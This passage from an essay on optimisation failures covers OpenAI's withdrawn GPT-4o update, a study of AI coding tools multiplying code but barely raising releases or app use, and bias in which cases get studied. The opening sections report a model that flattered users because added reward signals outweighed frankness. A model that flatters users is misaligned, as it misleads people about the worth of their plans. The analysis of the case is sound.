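Individually harmless changes can combine to produce a bad result. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point less than a frank one on the main signal, but 2 points more on each of two new signals. If one new signal gets 20% of the weight and the main signal keeps 80%, the frank answer scores higher overall by 0.4 points. If both new signals get 20%, the main signal keeps only 60% and the flattering answer scores higher by 0.2 points. A developer who tested each new signal separately would not see the problem.

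Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for flattery, its other automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial could not expose the problem because it depended on the same kind of approval as the new reward signal.

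The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to test for flattery in future and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even if the metrics were good.

OpenAI chose the reward signals, and users supplied the ratings but may not have known how the company would use them. Users could read the answers they received, but someone whose plan had just been called brilliant could not easily tell that everyone else was getting the same praise. The company's staff could compare many conversations and could undo the change everywhere at once, which tomato breeders could not do with theirs.

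This evidence comes from a company describing its own mistake, and it includes no figures. OpenAI calls it an early assessment and did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. The explanation is plausible because it fits the controlled studies of reward models. The withdrawal did not remove user approval from training. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, describes ratings as a normal part of how the company shapes its models and attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. A milder tendency to flatter would have been much harder to notice over a weekend.

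### More code, but not more use

AI tools have recently given software developers a way to produce far more code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. These are the estimated effects of using all three generations of tools, from those that complete a line of code to agents that work alone:

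| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. In their model, if output at one stage is multiplied by A, output at the next stage is multiplied by

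G = (0.75 / A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

The researchers fitted their model, which they describe as highly stylised, to the effects of the simplest tools. Even if A is infinite, G is only about 1.59, because people at the next stage cannot keep up. Over the five steps from lines of code to releases, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. Releases actually rose by more, and the researchers suggest that newer agents help with later stages as well as with writing code.

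Software users gained even less, as far as anyone can measure. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Yet the total use of each month's new apps over their first three months was flat or falling in all three stores where the researchers could track it. They measured use by ratings in Apple's store and by downloads for Android apps and Chrome browser extensions. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

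Demirer and colleagues go too far in taking these results to rule out that the extra apps helped people find ones that suited them better. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 in mid-2026, while the share with at least ten downloads fell only from 82% to 69% during 2025. The number of new extensions with at least ten downloads therefore probably increased. A few of them may have been much better for their users than anything available before, without raising total downloads.

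Caution is also warranted because the new agents had been available for little more than a year, people take time to discover apps, and the figures leave out software that companies write for their own use. The estimated increase in coding also depends on the method. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) examined more than 30 million commits and estimated that AI had raised code contributions by 3.6%. That estimate is not directly comparable with the 180%, partly because Demirer and colleagues measured the effect on people who adopted particular tools.

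Nobody in this case set commits as the goal for the whole industry. Developers chose tools that made coding faster, and each decided what to release. The public could reject the resulting apps by not downloading them, which was easier than rejecting the results in any of the other cases, and mostly did. This limited the harm to wasted effort and more crowded app stores, but developers were still releasing apps that went unused in the spring of 2026.

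### Which cases attract study

These cases cannot be used to estimate how often optimisation goes wrong, because failures attract more attention than successes. Geneticists have a reason to study why tomatoes lost their flavour, but few people would fund a study of why a new kettle works as well as the old one. OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and only the one it withdrew became famous.

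The distortion can be large. Suppose one product in a hundred gets worse by its users' standards, and researchers publish studies of half of those failures but only one in a hundred of the other products. About a third of the published cases would then be failures, compared with 1% of all products.

Successes can be unrepresentative too. Nordhaus could measure the price of light over thousands of years because a lumen from a wood fire is the same as a lumen from a bulb. Friendship and pleasant streets have no similar unit, so a decline in either could go unrecorded. Slow harms are easy to miss. For example, breeders had been selecting uniform tomatoes for about 70 years before anyone identified the gene responsible.

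A fairer test would begin with a list of ordinary purchases, such as the one statisticians use to measure inflation. Researchers could pick items at random, ask people what they value in each, and compare old and new versions on those qualities without knowing in advance which would do better. They would also need to ask people who do not buy the product but are affected by it.
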